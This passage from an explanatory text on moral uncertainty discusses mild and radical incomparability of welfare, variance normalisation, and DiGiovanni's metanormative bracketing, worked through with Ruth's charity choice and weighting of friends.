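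As with Jones's and Smith's preferences, there may be no exact fact about how the hens' suffering compares with the person's gain. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish mild from radical incomparability. On a mild view, becoming an outstanding clarinettist is better than becoming a mediocre philosopher, but excellent careers in music and philosophy are incomparable. On a radical view, two kinds of value can never be weighed against each other. If this were true of different people's welfare, an act that is better for one person and worse for another would never be better or worse overall.

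Welfare seems quite likely to be mildly incomparable between people. Most people are sure that a broken leg is worse than someone else's mild headache but have no idea how it compares with a stranger's week of anxiety. Utilitarians can accept gaps of that size. Radical incomparability, which would leave hardly any act better than another, is much less plausible.

### How incomparability spreads

A theory that gives no verdict can prevent other theories from giving one. In the charity example, the expected value of a gift to the malaria charity was between 66 lower and 9 higher than that of a gift to the wish-granting charity, depending on how likely it was that a larger population would exhaust the world's resources. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.7 in a utilitarian view that counts those distant effects, and 0.3 in a view on which only the children she can help now matter. On the second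 view, the malaria charity is better by 10.

At the low end of the range, the difference in expected choiceworthiness is 0.7 × (−66) + 0.3 × 10 = −43.2. At the high end it is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 10 = 9.3. Because these results range from negative to positive, neither gift is better overall. The view about the children is clear, but it would need a credence above about 0.87 to determine which gift is better.

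Even a tiny credence in radical incomparability can prevent someone from reaching a verdict. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the other 0.01% to a theory on which one person's welfare can never be compared with another's. She can either save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. Because that theory does not rank these acts, any choiceworthiness numbers are compatible with it, including 1 for saving the lives and a trillion for preventing the headache. On those numbers, preventing the headache has the higher expected choiceworthiness. So if she requires a verdict that holds on every set of numbers, she will never get one.

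They reply that the radical theory does not share a scale with utilitarianism. If values are incomparable within the radical theory, it would be odd to compare them with another theory's values. They therefore give the two theories equal variance, so the radical theory can favour preventing the headache at most about as strongly as utilitarianism favours saving the lives. Since she has far more credence in utilitarianism, saving the lives comes out better on every set of numbers.

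This works well for a theory that hardly anyone believes. It does not help Ruth, because even with equal variances, the unclear view can still cancel the clear one if it has more than half of her credence. Many people who find the arguments for cluelessness convincing will be in her position. The philosopher Christian Tarsney raised another objection. If one theory values only pleasure, and another values both pleasure and beauty but cannot compare them, the two should surely agree about pleasure, yet this answer treats them as having nothing in common. MacAskill and colleagues are not convinced that this is a mistake, but they suggest that anyone who thinks it is could give pleasure and beauty equal variance within the second theory, and then compare the value each theory gives to pleasure.

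### Setting aside views that give no verdict

In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni proposed another solution, metanormative bracketing, which applies to whole moral views the idea that Kollin and colleagues applied to beneficiaries. A view here includes a moral theory, a way of forming credences and a rule for choosing. To compare two acts, a person looks for the largest groups of views that, taken together, favour one act over the other. If every such group favours the same act, she should prefer it.

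Ruth has two views, a utilitarian one and one about the children. Neither the utilitarian view alone nor the two views together yield a verdict. The view about the children does when taken alone, so she should give to the malaria charity.

The method also takes account of how much is at stake on each view. Suppose Ruth still has a credence of 0.7 in the utilitarian view, which permits either gift. She has a credence of 0.2 in a view that favours the malaria charity by 10, and 0.1 in one that favours the wish-granting charity by 30. If she chose the gift most likely to be permissible, the malaria charity would win by 0.9 to 0.8. On DiGiovanni's method, she sets the utilitarian view aside and weights the other two by credence. The malaria charity's advantage is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = −1, so she should give to the wish-granting charity.

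DiGiovanni wants to avoid concluding that nothing is clearly wrong. Someone clueless about distant effects cannot say that kicking a puppy has worse consequences overall than leaving it alone, since the kick might, however improbably, prevent a catastrophe. But the kick is wrong on nearly every view that reaches a verdict, and it isn't recommended on the others. A person can therefore condemn it without claiming to know its distant effects or denying that they matter.

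Comparisons between pairs of acts can again go in a circle. To deal with this, DiGiovanni first rules out any act X if some other act beats both X and everything X beats. If circles remain, and the views share a scale, he scores each act by adding the margins by which it wins and subtracting those by which it loses. Suppose A beats B by 20, B beats C by 1, and C beats A by 2. The scores are then 18 for A, −19 for B and 1 for C, so A is the best choice.

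DiGiovanni concedes that his method has no clearly correct way of counting views. Suppose the 0.3 view now favours the wish-granting charity by 10. If Ruth counts her utilitarianism as one view, it gives no verdict, and she must choose the wish-granting charity. But she could also count it as two views, one about the children and one about future people. The part about the children favours the malaria charity by 9, and still favours it when combined with the 0.3 view, since 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 10 = 3.3. The part about future people favours the wish-granting charity or neither, so combined with the 0.3 view it favours the wish-granting charity. The largest groups now disagree, so she may give to either, although only the way she divides her beliefs has changed.

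The method is also very sensitive to the ends of a range. In the earlier case, the 0.3 view favours the malaria charity by 10. Suppose the utilitarian verdict runs from −66 to −5. Both views together then favour the wish-granting charity throughout. If the top of the range is −4, each view favours a different charity and they reach no joint verdict, so both gifts are permissible. If the top is 0.1, the utilitarian view no longer has a verdict of its own, so Ruth sets it aside and must give to the malaria charity. One slightly favourable estimate has removed a view that is almost entirely against this gift. DiGiovanni ignores such a view because it has no complaint whichever act Ruth chooses. That seems right when a range is evenly balanced, but not when nearly all of it lies on one side.

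Views that assume a great deal of knowledge can still dominate the decision. Suppose Ruth gives a credence of 0.05 to a view that puts exact probabilities on the distant future and favours the wish-granting charity by 1,000. Because this view has a verdict, she has to include it, and its weighted value of 50 (0.05 × 1,000) outweighs the 3 from the view about the children. DiGiovanni answers that the reasons behind such estimates are weak, so we shouldn't assume that 1,000 units on that view amount to 1,000 on another. But Ruth has already allowed for weak reasons by giving the view a low credence. He denies that he is simply multiplying the stakes by the strength of the reasons, but he has not explained how else to compare them.

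Ruth's friends can also gain weight if she sets aside utilitarianism when it gives no verdict. If she is clueless about the distant effects of helping anyone, and the partial view considers only the effects she can foresee, the partial view alone decides. Her friend then counts ten times as much as a stranger, although she is still 80% sure that they count equally.

### Which differences settle a choice

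Suppose Ruth can judge by the foreseeable benefits, and her friend would gain one unit. If a stranger would also gain one, she should help her friend, and she can know this without a common measure. If the stranger would gain five, she should help the stranger, because none of the figures she takes seriously gives her friend a weight above 4.6. If the stranger would gain two or three, the answer depends on which value she holds fixed and where in her range her credence lies. More arithmetic won't settle it, because she has no good reason to prefer one set of inputs over another.

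Conclusions based on very large differences are safer still. The aid programme was ahead of an evening helping a friend by 10 to 0.9, and it is still ahead by 10 to 9 if friends count ten times as much. The gift is therefore better on both of Ruth's views, so she doesn't have to compare them.

The figure of ten is invented, and someone who takes seriously the view that friends count a thousand times as much would need a larger difference before the views she finds plausible agreed. Harry would enjoy the chicken more and is unsure how much the birds count, so he can reasonably order either dish. He should distrust any exact figure for how sure of equality he must be before he gives up the chicken.
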